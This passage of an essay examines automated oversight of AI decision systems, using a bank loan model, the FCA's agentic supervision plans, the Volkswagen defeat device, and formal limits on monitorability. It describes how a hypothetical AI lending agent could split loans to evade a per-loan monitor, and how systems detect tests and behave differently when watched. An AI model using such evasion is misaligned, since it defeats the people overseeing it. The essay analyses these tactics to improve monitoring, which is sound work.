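| Monitor | decisions as the system makes them | during operation | warn, and perhaps correct | compares each loan with five times the applicant's income |
| Enforcer | warnings and the response to them | when someone ignores a warning | alert others or suspend a permission | informs the national authority, or suspends the system's power to pay out |
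| Ethics bot | one person's past choices | before that person's own software acts | steer that software | keeps a customer's borrowing app away from lenders that finance coal |

The cancer patient is Etzioni and Etzioni's own example. The interrogator would establish whether the bank's program used information taken illegally from a hospital or inferred the illness from purchases such as a wig and vitamin supplements, an inference they say was legal in the United States at the time. This is the most ambitious of the five jobs because it requires explaining a single decision. But part of the work could be routine. If the bank records where each column of its data came from, an investigator can check whether any of it came from a hospital. Without such a record, even a very capable interrogator might be unable to tell, since the stolen data and the inference could lead to the same decision.

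The monitor and the enforcer differ mainly in their powers. In the Etzionis' example, an enforcer warns a military contractor that hackers keep breaking into its computers. If the contractor ignores the warnings, the enforcer tells the contractor's clients or suspends its security clearance. That is a serious penalty for a program to impose, and it is hard to reconcile with the Etzionis' wish to avoid "strong" controls and their insistence that people have the final say.

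They face the same difficulty with drivers who want to override a self-driving car. They compromise by having the car normally obey, but letting its software overrule the driver if the override leads to dangerous driving. In a footnote, they reconcile this with human control by arguing that anyone can escape the monitor by not using the car. At the bank, a credit officer could not force through a loan above the cap, but the bank could switch the whole system off. Management would then still have authority over the system, while the person handling the case may have none.

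An ethics bot infers a person's moral preferences from their behaviour and passes them to software that acts for that person, for example by setting an investment program to buy shares only in green companies. This hardly counts as oversight. The bot may also infer the wrong preferences, because it would learn from someone's weekly gambling even if they wished they didn't gamble.

### The circuit breaker

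In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the Etzionis argue that a guardian program only needs to be capable enough that the AI system it supervises cannot outwit it. This is their answer to the objection that a guardian would have to be at least as advanced as the system, and so at least as hard to trust. They compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is reliable, much simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects, and can also be tripped by hand. In *Keeping AI Legal*, however, they write that guardians "will need to become smarter" as the systems they oversee improve. The comparison does not fit this later claim, because a circuit breaker does not need upgrading when the appliances become more intelligent.

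Both claims can be true of different harms. A breaker prevents wires from overheating because overheating has a simple sign, too much current, and all the current in the circuit passes through the breaker. It works the same way whether a kettle or a faulty heater is responsible. But it offers little protection against electrocution, because a typical breaker trips at about 16 amperes, while less than a tenth of an ampere through the chest can kill a person. To prevent electrocution, electricians fit a different device, which is also simple but required somebody to find the right thing to measure. It compares the current flowing out with the current flowing back and cuts the power if some has leaked away.

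Some harms from the loan system have signs like this. A program can check the five-times cap with only two numbers, even though the model weighs two hundred details to predict repayment. It can just as easily stop the system if the system lends more than a set sum in a day, or if the share of applications granted jumps overnight from 60% to 95%. In all these cases, checking the decision is much easier than making it.

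Discrimination in a single decision usually has no such sign. A guardian can't determine whether a model wrongly refused an applicant because of her postcode without some idea of what a fair model would have decided, and working that out is nearly as hard as building the fair model. A gap in approval rates between groups is easy to calculate once somebody has the data, but it may have a lawful explanation, so it can be grounds for an inquiry but not proof of discrimination. Similarly, a guardian can easily count the posts that a moderation program removes, but it can't determine whether one of them was satire without interpreting the post.

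Simple guardians are also easier to get around. Suppose the bank replaces its model with an AI agent and rewards it for the amount it lends. A customer who earns €40,000 wants €300,000, seven and a half times their income. The agent could arrange two loans of €150,000, each under the cap, and a monitor that checks one loan at a time would pass both. If the bank has the monitor add up each customer's loans, the agent could lend the second half to the customer's spouse. Each repair makes the guardian more complicated, so the analogy is safest where the monitored system cannot cause the harm without producing the sign.

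### Whose values does the guardian enforce?

Even a perfect guardian needs somebody to tell it what to enforce. Rahwan starts from the "human in the loop", a person who supervises an automated system, corrects its mistakes and answers for the harm it does. Rahwan considers this adequate when everyone agrees on the goal, as with a pilot supervising an autopilot. When a system affects many people with conflicting interests, those people must also agree on which values it should trade off and who should bear the burdens. Rahwan calls this "society in the loop" and describes it as human in the loop plus a social contract.

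Lending shows why the extra step matters. Suppose 1,000 people apply in each of two districts, and 800 in the first and 600 in the second would repay. A bank with perfect foresight would grant exactly those loans. A monitor that requires equal treatment of everyone who would repay raises no alarm, but one that requires equal approval rates does, because the rates are 80% and 60%. To satisfy the second monitor with the same number of loans, the bank would have to grant 700 in each district, refusing 100 people who would have repaid and lending to 100 who would default. Both monitors work correctly, and improving their software would not settle which one the bank should install.

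The Etzionis answer by dividing values into two groups. Legislatures and courts decide which values bind everyone, and ethics bots handle choices that society leaves to the individual. This works for charitable giving, but it doesn't work for the two districts if the law doesn't specify how to measure fairness, because one customer's preference would then decide what happens to other applicants.

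Rahwan proposes several ways to find out what the public wants, including an online survey about driverless cars that had collected over 30 million decisions by 2017. He also suggests analysing reactions on social media, combining people's preferences by formal voting methods, or asking what rules people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. These methods can give conflicting results, and Rahwan doesn't say which should prevail. He takes seriously the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that the public cannot be well informed about every policy, but replies that experts alone cannot dictate a society's values.

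The proposal therefore does more to identify the missing decision than to make it. But Rahwan gives that decision a realistic timescale by comparing it to public feedback on legislation. The public would debate the fairness rule every few years, while the monitor would apply it thousands of times a day. Rahwan supports the Etzionis' oversight programs for applying the rule, and imagines one that measures a news filter's bias in real time and raises an alarm when the bias exceeds a set threshold.

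### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Financial companies have adopted agents quickly, but there is much less public evidence that they have adopted guardians. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA to prepare trials of agents with retail customers. According to CIO Dive, a June 2026 report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. That means about 58% of all the firms had given agents autonomy.

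Reassured, a British life insurance intermediary, uses an AI auditor. Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services* reports that the software audits all two million of the company's monthly calls. If calls average five minutes, listening to them all would take about a thousand full-time staff. This supports the argument from volume, although the software checks phone calls and not another algorithm.

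Regulators have the same problem with volume. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the FCA is preparing to supervise about 60,000 businesses for money laundering, in addition to the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it already regulates. Its existing tools are modest. It uses predictive AI to give its Supervision Hub staff information as they work, and a voice bot to direct callers to the right organisation. Rathi said in June 2026 that the FCA was also exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, to work alongside human judgement and tackle market abuse faster.

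The most detailed plan comes from a review that the FCA's board commissioned. Sheldon Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, recommends an "agentic supervisory model" and describes it by how much the agents do:

- At the lowest levels, they search, summarise and draft for a supervisor who stays fully in control.
- With more autonomy, they watch risk indicators, connect evidence from different firms and suggest further enquiries.
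- At the highest level Mills describes for supervision, they prepare information requests and other actions for a supervisor to approve, and escalate unusual cases.

Mills's general scale for AI in finance has one more step, at which AI acts continuously within agreed limits and people only observe the results. The examples for supervisors don't include this step, and people would still make all decisions on intervention and enforcement. In the Etzionis' terms, the FCA would have AI monitors and auditors but no AI enforcers.

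Monitoring many firms at once is probably the most useful part of the plan. If every bank using a faulty loan model sent its data to a regulator's program, the program could detect wrongful refusals that look too few to report at any single bank. This requires firms to supply timely data in a standard format, which Mills expects to be harder for small firms. Mills also warns that closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking unless the FCA sets its tolerances with care, a concern similar to the Etzionis' point about full enforcement.

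The FCA has since embraced the general idea. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that it plans to become an "agentic regulator", automating more of its supervisory work and intervening sooner. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, Rathi's draft speech for 22 October 2026 was more cautious. It suggested that agents could help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while specialists would still make the difficult judgements. Those specialists would depend on the agents to bring them the right cases, much as Fitsilis's regulator depends on whoever ranks the public's complaints.

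## What a monitor can see

A program can read every loan decision a bank makes, but it can use only the information it receives. In the seven-decision log, the monitor missed decision 2 because the applicant's verified income was in a database it could not read. One can prove in a few lines that the same limit applies to any supervisor, whether a person, a simple program or an AI model.

### The basic limit

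Let *t* be a trace and *o*(*t*) the observation that the monitor receives from it. For the loan system, the function *o* drops the verified income and copies the rest. The monitor is a function *M* that turns an observation into a verdict, so its verdict on *t* is *M*(*o*(*t*)).

Suppose that run *a* keeps the rule, run *b* breaks it, and *o*(*a*) = *o*(*b*). Then *M*(*o*(*a*)) = *M*(*o*(*b*)), because a function gives the same output for the same input, so no monitor can judge both runs correctly. If the verdict is "kept", the monitor misses *b*, and if it is "broken", the monitor raises a false alarm on *a*. A verdict of "undecided" avoids either error but settles neither case.

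Decision 2 is an example of *b*. The applicant declared €40,000 but earned €25,000, and borrowed €150,000. An applicant who declared €40,000, really earned it and also borrowed €150,000 would be an example of *a*, and the log entries for the two would be identical.

Randomizing the monitor's decision doesn't help either. If it raises an alarm on this entry with probability *p*, it wrongly flags the honest applicant with probability *p* and misses the dishonest one with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 100%, so changing *p* lowers one only by raising the other. Likewise, if a fair loan model and an unfair one would produce the same observations, no analysis of those observations can tell them apart, however much computing power it uses.

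If no observation can come from both a run that keeps the rule and a run that breaks it, then a faultless monitor of finished runs is possible in principle, because it could look up the right verdict for each observation in a table. Whether a log is adequate therefore depends on the rule being monitored. The bank's log may be adequate for checking a limit on total daily lending but useless for detecting discrimination.

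### What a loan log leaves out

A typical log contains the application, the model's score and the outcome. At least five things that matter for judging the loan system are often missing:

- **The applicant's group.** Without ethnicity in the log, 200 refusals spread evenly across ethnic groups look the same as 200 refusals that nearly all fall on one group.
- **What a refused applicant would have repaid.** A refusal that saved the bank from a default looks the same as one that turned away a reliable customer.
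- **The reasons used.** The entry "score too low" is the same whether the model relied on the applicant's debts or their postcode.
- **Harm that appears later.** On the day of the decision, a borrower who will repay comfortably looks the same as one who will fall behind in month 20.
- **Actions outside the logged channel.** If the bank's chatbot talks someone out of applying, the log is as empty as if that person had never wanted a loan. (AI agents can act through many more channels, though their reasoning text and internal activations also give a monitor more to read.)

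When data on people's ethnicity is missing, researchers sometimes guess it. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, a study of how to regulate lending models, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) inferred each borrower's ethnicity from their name and address, much as the US consumer finance regulator does. Wrong guesses tend to make differences between groups look smaller because they mix the groups together, but they can also exaggerate those differences if the misclassified people differ from the rest.

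It is harder to find out whether refused applicants would have repaid, because they never received the credit and no database records the outcome. Blattner and colleagues had credit files for 50,000 people whose credit card applications lenders had rejected. To test models under recession conditions, they assumed that all of them would default in a bad economy and none in a good one. That assumption is fine for an illustration, but a real supervisor could not base a penalty on it.

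Even for loans that the bank grants, evidence arrives slowly. The same study counts defaults up to 24 months after a customer opens a credit card. By that measure, if a bank started using a model in January 2028, the first complete results would arrive in January 2030, when the bank may already have replaced the model.

### The Volkswagen case

Volkswagen's regulators had accurate instruments but used them in the wrong place. They tested cars on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds a car still while its wheels turn. The car follows a prescribed speed curve while instruments measure the exhaust. The American city-driving test lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that authorities standardise and publish the conditions so that an independent party can run the test fairly. Because the conditions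 are public, manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like.

Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests using the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notice quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*. Contag and colleagues reconstructed the details from the engine software, where the relevant code had the innocuous name "acoustic condition". If temperatures and air pressure were within certain limits when the engine started, the software treated the trip as a test. It then checked the distance driven over time against upper and lower limits stored for each of up to seven test profiles. Once the car had gone outside the limits of every profile, the software switched to settings that polluted more. Some versions from December 2014, when California's regulator was already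 investigating, also checked the steering wheel.

If the software misclassified a road trip as a test, the car just ran cleanly for longer. Only the opposite error, which would make the car pollute during a test, could expose the company.

According to the US Justice Department, the scheme began when engineers and managers realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough customers.

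The problem came to light because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road. Neither the manufacturers' own checks on cars in use nor the EPA's laboratory tests had revealed it. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment and drove them over five routes in California. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. One car exceeded it by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. The third stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

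On the dynamometer, the two worst cars had passed easily, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre. The engineers started the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less, so cold starts could not explain the difference. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or allege cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

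The California Air Resources Board (CARB) made the accusation public in September 2015, in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the total at about 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with emissions of up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

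In terms of the proof, a clean car and a Volkswagen produced the same observation on the dynamometer, so more precise instruments there would not have revealed the violation. The road measurements were much noisier, but they did reveal it, because the engineers took them where the cars behaved differently. Where and when one observes therefore matters as much as how precisely one measures. This applies to road tests too. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, one of the two Volkswagens averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.21, but on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h that same Volkswagen stayed below the limit.

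High emissions on the road do not by themselves prove cheating. ICCT (2019) defines a defeat device as a change to the engine or its emission controls that increases pollution in normal use outside the official test, unless the change is necessary for cold starts, safety or protecting the engine. To establish why a car's emissions are high, an investigator usually has to inspect the engine and its emission controls.

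Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched 926 versions of engine software for Volkswagen's way of recognising tests, and it found potential defeat devices in 406. They estimate that the program is at least a hundred times faster than dynamometer testing. But it looks for stored distance curves, so it would not detect a device that works differently. They found such a device by hand in the software of the Fiat 500X, which cleans its catalyst less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine starts, while the European test at the time lasted about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test.

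Regulators responded by making their tests less predictable. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA added screening for defeat devices to its checks, and CARB told manufacturers it would use enhanced testing procedures for modern diesel cars.

### Three ways to see more

If a monitor cannot distinguish a proper loan decision from an improper one, the supervisor can demand a fuller record, send the system test cases, or make an assumption that rules out one of the two.

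**Richer records** are the obvious remedy for decision 2. If the bank adds verified income to the log, the monitor can tell apart the two applicants who declared €40,000. This takes more storage and staff time, and it puts applicants' privacy at greater risk. The supervised company also usually writes the record, so a bank could log the reasons its model is supposed to use while the model uses others.

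Even with better record-keeping, a bank can't tell whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has to lend to some of them to find out. Suppose it lends €5,000 each to 100 people picked at random from those its model refused. If 40 default and the bank loses €3,000 on each, the test costs €120,000, less any interest the others pay, and shows that roughly 50% to 70% of refused applicants would repay. The 40 borrowers who default also end up with damaged credit records.

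A monitor can use test inputs to find behaviour that has not yet come up, or that it cannot explain from the log. If a regulator submits two applications that differ only in the postcode and gets different answers, the postcode caused the difference, at least for that pair. But the regulator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible applications, since even thirty yes-or-no details allow more than a billion combinations.

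The company may also recognise the tests. Uber used data analysis to spot and reject ride requests from city transport officials, as Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*. A bank could probably recognise invented applicants just as easily, since no credit bureau would have a file on them. Cohen and colleagues propose forbidding companies to evade such tests and letting agencies run them from inside the company's systems. Inside access allows more thorough experiments but also makes the tests easier for the company to detect, so the agency should check the results against the log of real decisions.

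**Assumptions** are the least demanding option. The supervisor might assume that the bank's model stays fixed, so that old test results still apply. The monitor then has to be right only about runs that fit the assumption, which removes some of the troublesome pairs in the proof. Statistical assumptions can also turn partial observations into estimates with a known margin of error.

If the assumption is false, the monitor's verdicts may be wrong and nothing in the log would show it. The emissions tests depended on the assumption that cars behave on the road as they do on the dynamometer. Some assumptions are easy to check. The bank can detect a substituted model by comparing the running model's digital fingerprint with that of the version it tested, but this would not expose a defeat device that was already in the tested version.

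### What access regulators need

Cohen and colleagues, a group based mainly at Georgetown Law in Washington, propose that US agencies have access to both technical and non-technical information.

| Form of access | What the regulator gets | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box testing | outputs for inputs of its choice | decisions on paired applications |
| Disclosure | code, data, model parameters, records of experiments | models that the bank trained but did not use |
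| Full reproducibility | everything needed to repeat the training or the exact outputs | a copy that reproduces every past decision |
| Non-technical information | lines of responsibility, internal messages, staff policies, dealings with outsiders | emails about why the bank chose this model |

The models that a bank discarded may be the most revealing item in the table. If one was as accurate as the model the bank chose and refused fewer minority applicants, the bank has to explain its choice. Source code is more useful when people wrote the software's decision rules, and an agency might then want all of it.

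Sometimes the information does not exist, or the company claims it doesn't. Cohen and colleagues would therefore let agencies order companies to generate it, for example by running experiments on their own users to measure the effect of a misleading design. This power seems necessary because a bank could otherwise avoid awkward findings by never looking for them.

Full reproducibility is the most demanding form of access. It takes a great deal of storage, labour and computing power, and it may rule out some engineering methods. Cohen and colleagues would reserve it for systems where mistakes could be disastrous, such as power grids and voting machines, and for companies that have already cheated a regulator. On that basis, most lenders would not have to provide it.

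Companies often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or customers' data. The paper says that these concerns can be real but that some are probably pretexts. It suggests letting researchers work with the data in secure facilities, or using cryptographic methods to prove that a system has some property without revealing anything else. It also calls for strict limits on passing the information to criminal, immigration and national security investigators.

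### When the regulator sees only a summary

Even with full access, officials may be unable to understand a model with hundreds of inputs. Blattner and colleagues treat this problem as a game between a lender and a regulator. The lender builds a model *f* that uses an applicant's details, *x*, to predict how likely they are to repay, and wants the predictions to be as accurate as possible. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap between ethnic groups or predictions that hold up in a recession. The regulator sees only *Ef*, a simple description of how the predictions vary with a few chosen details. *Ef* is the set of coefficients from a linear regression of the predictions on those details.

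*E* works like the observation function *o*, except that it applies to models instead of traces. Many models share the same description, and the regulator can't tell them apart, so it can only prescribe a description and let the lender choose any model that fits. In the version that Blattner and colleagues solve, the lender follows the regulator's instructions for the part of the model that the description covers and chooses the rest as it would have anyway.

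Alternatively, the regulator can ban complex models and permit only those simple enough for it to read in full. The lender can then hide nothing, but the predictions get worse. To compare the two policies, let *f*ᴸ be the lender's ideal model and *f*ᴿ the regulator's. For any function *h*, let *D*(*h*) be the average squared error that remains after the best linear description of *h* in terms of the chosen details. If both policies use the same details, restricting the lender to simple models is better for the regulator when

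*D*(*f*ᴸ − *f*ᴿ) > *D*(*f*ᴿ).

Simple models are better when the disagreement between the two sides is harder to describe than the regulator's own ideal model. When the disagreement is easier to describe, it is better to allow a complex model and constrain its description.

The paper's lending example, with some invented numbers, shows how this works. Half of all applicants have defaulted before, and some have a credit line secured on their home, independently of past defaults. In the lender's ideal model, the credit line raises the predicted chance of repayment by 4 percentage points on average. The regulator, worried about a recession, wants it to lower the prediction by 2 points. They agree that the effect differs by 16 points between people with and without a past default. The description covers only past defaults.

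If the regulator allows the complex model, it must accept the hidden disagreement of 6 points, a loss of 6² = 36. If it requires a simple model based on past defaults, it gives up everything the credit line could have added, a loss of 2² + 16²/4 = 68. (Both figures omit the same factor for how common credit lines are.) The complex model is therefore better. If the effect differed by only 8 points instead of 16, the simple model's loss would be 2² + 8²/4 = 20, and the simple model would be better.

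The regulator could also ask for a description that covers the credit line instead of past defaults. It could then correct the whole disagreement, and the lender could keep the complex model. Blattner and colleagues prove more generally that the best description targets whatever the two sides disagree about. Many tools for explaining AI models instead try to capture as much of a model's average behaviour as possible. For a regulator concerned about ethnic gaps, the best details to describe are those that predict an applicant's group, even if they predict repayment poorly.

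They tested this on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models used 518 details per person, while the simple models and the descriptions each used five. They approved everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%, and measured the results on files not used for training.

| Model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (points) | Prediction error |
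|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unconstrained | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |
| Complex, general description | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted description | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |

The targeted description removed the approval gap with less loss of accuracy than either simple model. A gap in predicted repayment remained, though, and the regulator's simple model did slightly better on that measure. If a bank approved people at a different threshold, or used the predictions to set interest rates, some of the difference between groups could return.

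When the lender and the regulator agree on who will repay but care about different groups of applicants, a ban on complex models only does harm. A flexible enough model can be accurate for every group, but a simple model has to compromise between them, which creates a conflict between the lender and the regulator.

The results favour complex models with good descriptions, but they assume that the regulator knows where it disagrees with the lender and gets an honest description of the model actually in use. Volkswagen's regulators had neither advantage. A regulator that suspected a lender of hiding something, but did not know what, could not choose the right five details to ask about, so it would have a stronger case for insisting on a simple model.

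## Which rules can be checked by watching

Even if the bank's log gave the monitor everything that happens in the loan system, including verified incomes, applicants' ethnicity and the reasons the model used, the monitor still couldn't check some rules. It only receives what has happened so far, and whether the bank follows a rule may depend on what happens later or on what would have happened to a different applicant.

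### Rules as sets of traces

Researchers who study runtime monitors treat a rule as the set of traces it permits. They usually assume that traces are infinite, since a loan system, for example, has no planned last decision. The monitor has only the beginning of one trace. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), describes the standard setting, in which the monitor observes every event but has no model of how the system works, so it must treat any continuation as possible. Its verdict is "broken" if no continuation would satisfy the rule, "kept" if every continuation would, and "undecided" otherwise. Later events therefore cannot change a verdict of "broken" or "kept".

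The verdicts in the seven-decision log were about single loans. For the run as a whole, the rule is that the system never lends more than five times an applicant's income. If the monitor has a perfect view, the verdict is undecided after decision 1 and broken from decision 2 onwards, even if every later loan complies. A bank that also wants to detect the second breach has to apply the rule to each loan separately.

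"No refusal without a recorded reason" is a *safety rule*, meaning that every breach happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can repair it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls such a breach "finitely observable" and "irremediable". If the system refuses someone at 10:02 and the reason field is empty, the breach happens at 10:02. But if the rule lets staff fill in the reason later, with no time limit, an empty field does not prove a breach. The monitor also checks only that the bank recorded a reason, so it would accept "score too low".

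"Every appeal is eventually answered" is a *liveness rule*, which no finite record can refute. An appeal that has waited 400 days may get its answer on day 401. No finite record can confirm this particular rule either, so the verdict is always "undecided". Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) prove this in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* by showing that any record can continue in a way that breaks the rule, with appeals still arriving and the bank never answering again, or in a way that keeps it, with the bank answering every appeal.

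Some liveness rules are easier to check. If the bank must publish its lending criteria at some point, the monitor can confirm compliance on the day of publication, although it can never prove a breach. But Bauer notes in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) that most liveness rules in the literature are not monitorable.

### What "monitorable" promises

A rule is *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. All safety rules are monitorable, as Bollig's notes show. If the record so far has not settled the verdict, some continuation must break the rule, since otherwise the verdict would already be "kept". By the definition of a safety rule, that breach can be detected after finitely many events.

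A rule can be monitorable even if a monitor would miss some ways of breaking it. Suppose a bank must eventually answer every appeal, and must never let the officer who refused a loan decide the appeal. This rule is monitorable because the wrong officer could always decide the next appeal, which would show that the bank had broken the rule. But if the bank discarded every appeal, the monitor would never reach a verdict. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every rule of this kind, however complicated, combines a safety rule with a liveness rule. Asking which of the two parts people care about is probably more useful than asking whether the whole rule is monitorable.

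Researchers also disagree about the definition of monitorability. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) finds rules that are monitorable under some definitions and not under others. The weakest definition in the hierarchy of Amjad and colleagues requires only that at least one possible record would produce a verdict. Suppose a bank must either obtain a certificate before its first loan or eventually answer every appeal. If it gets the certificate first, the monitor can immediately report that the rule was kept. If it lends without one, only the part about appeals remains, and the verdict will stay "undecided" forever. The rule is therefore monitorable under the weakest definition but not under the one used here. The strictest definition requires a definite verdict on every possible run. Even "no refusal without a recorded reason" fails it, because the monitor can never reach a definite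 verdict on a bank that always records its reasons.

### What a deadline changes

A deadline makes the appeals rule checkable. "Every appeal is answered within 30 days" is a safety rule, since it is broken when the thirtieth day ends without an answer. Bollig proves that a timed rule is monitorable if it requires some condition on the past to hold at every moment. The deadline has this form because it requires that, at every moment, no appeal has been waiting for more than 30 days.

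The monitor needs a clock as well as a log. Suppose an appeal arrives on 1 March and the appeals desk makes its next log entry on 20 April. A monitor that runs only when there is a new entry would report the missed deadline almost three weeks late. If the desk had closed for good, the monitor would never report the missed deadline. Bollig uses a similar example to argue that monitors may need timeouts. At the bank, an automatic log entry every midnight would be enough.

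But the new rule is not equivalent to the old one. A bank that always meets the 30-day deadline answers every appeal eventually, but a bank that misses it may still answer, for example on day 31. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar substitution for limits on average response times, where capping every response time gives a safety rule that only approximates the original. A bank that answers nine appeals in 5 days each and one in 45 averages 9 days but breaks a 30-day cap. A bank that takes 29 days over every appeal stays within the cap, although most people wait longer than they would at the first bank.

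The bank could keep the original wording and have the monitor give provisional verdicts, judging the run as if it had just ended. Amjad and colleagues object that such verdicts can depend on when one stops watching. If 40 appeals arrive each day and each takes a week, about 280 are open at any time, so the provisional verdict would be "broken" every day even if the bank answers every appeal. A supervisor would learn more from the age of the oldest open appeal.

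| Rule | Can watching prove a breach? | Can watching prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal without a recorded reason | yes, at the refusal | no |
| Every appeal is eventually answered | no | no |
| Every appeal is answered within 30 days | yes, when the time runs out | no |
| The bank publishes its lending criteria at some point | no | yes, on publication |
| The first log entry is a valid certificate | yes, at the first entry | yes, at the first entry |

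Several of the "no" entries change if the run ends. When the bank retires the system and closes the appeals desk, every unanswered appeal becomes a proven breach. An auditor can then determine whether the bank broke the rule, though this is of little use to the people who appealed.

### Rules that compare applicants

Another rule might be that two applicants who differ only in ethnicity must get the same answer. Here, a run is the handling of one application. When the system refuses a woman with a given income and debts, her run is permissible if the system would also refuse her counterpart from another ethnic group, and forbidden if it would accept that person. Her own run is identical in both cases, so no monitor can reach a verdict from it alone.

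Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a *hyperproperty*. An ordinary rule is a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each of which is a set of traces. Many secrecy rules are hyperproperties, because whether an output leaks a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.

Two runs are enough to prove a breach of the ethnicity rule. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any rule whose breaches can be proved with a fixed number of runs is equivalent to an ordinary safety rule for that many copies of the system running side by side. The bank could therefore send each application to a second copy of the model with the ethnicity changed, and raise an alarm if the answers differ. This goes beyond watching, since it requires access to the model and an invented applicant. It also fails if ethnicity isn't one of the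 model's inputs, because the two copies will then always agree, even if postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity. Changing the postcode as well would require deciding where the applicant would have lived if their ethnicity were different.

A monitor without access to the model has to wait for similar people to apply before it can compare how the model treats them. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) built a tool that stores every past decision and, for each new one, searches for similar inputs that led to a different output. It took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision, even for image classifiers with over 350 million parameters. Models trained to be robust or fair generally produced fewer violations, but many still produced some.

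A log of a model's decisions can refute a claim about the model but can't confirm it. For example, if two similar applicants get different answers, the model doesn't treat all similar people alike. But even if the log contains no such pair, the model might still give different answers to similar people who apply later.

Hardly any lender could keep the rule if it were taken literally, either. Suppose applicants count as similar if their incomes differ by at most €100 and everything else is the same. A model that refuses someone earning €20,000 and accepts an otherwise identical applicant earning €60,000 must change its answer somewhere in the 400 steps between them, and applicants on either side of that step would be similar but get different decisions. Gupta and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only pairs that actually occur. But a bank with 2,000 applications a day will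 get some pairs close to its cut-off, and a person will have to judge whether an alarm points to unfair treatment or only to similar applicants who fell on opposite sides of the cut-off.

Some comparisons are harder still. Suppose the bank must ensure that every refused applicant could have got a loan by changing something within their control, such as the amount. For every run that ends in a refusal, there has to be another possible run that ends in acceptance. Watching can't refute this, because the other run may be possible without having happened, and can't confirm it, because the next refusal may have no such alternative. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) proves that a broad class of rules with this structure is not monitorable. Someone with access to the model could search for the alternative directly. (Rules about the approval rates of whole groups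 also compare many runs, and a monitor can at best estimate whether the bank keeps them.)

### Standards that leave the set undrawn

So far, somebody has always specified exactly which traces the rule permits. When a law requires the bank to handle appeals "without undue delay", courts have to work out what it permits case by case. Twenty-five days may be far too long to correct a typing error in someone's income, while forty may be quick for an appeal involving suspected fraud. "Reasonable" and "without undue risk" are similarly imprecise, often deliberately, because legislators can't foresee every case.

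A program has to check the log against an exact rule, so someone chooses a proxy for the legal standard, such as the 30-day limit. The monitor may then apply the proxy perfectly and still be poor at identifying violations of the law. Suppose that, of 1,000 appeals, a court would find undue delay in 80. The monitor correctly flags all 50 that took longer than 30 days, but only 20 of those are among the 80. Measured against the law, its miss rate is 75%, because it overlooked 60 of the 80 violations, and its false alarm rate is about 3%, because it flagged 30 of the other 920 appeals.

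Better tools make it easier to state a proxy, but people still have to choose it. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a monitoring tool for decisions such as lending and hiring, and argue that such monitors can support the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. Users write fairness rules as short formulas about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of getting a loan given the applicant's group. As in the example of the two districts, someone has to choose the measure of fairness and how large a gap to accept.

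A bank that picks its own proxy has a reason to pick one it already meets. A regulator can publish a common proxy, but then staff know what the monitor measures and can send an empty reply on day 29. The proxy probably does less damage if an alarm only sends the case to a person and does not itself establish a breach. The bank again needs someone to check a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm, to find ones like the 60 that the monitor missed.

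### The impossibility arguments

Some authors argue that monitoring advanced AI is impossible in principle, partly on the basis of a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

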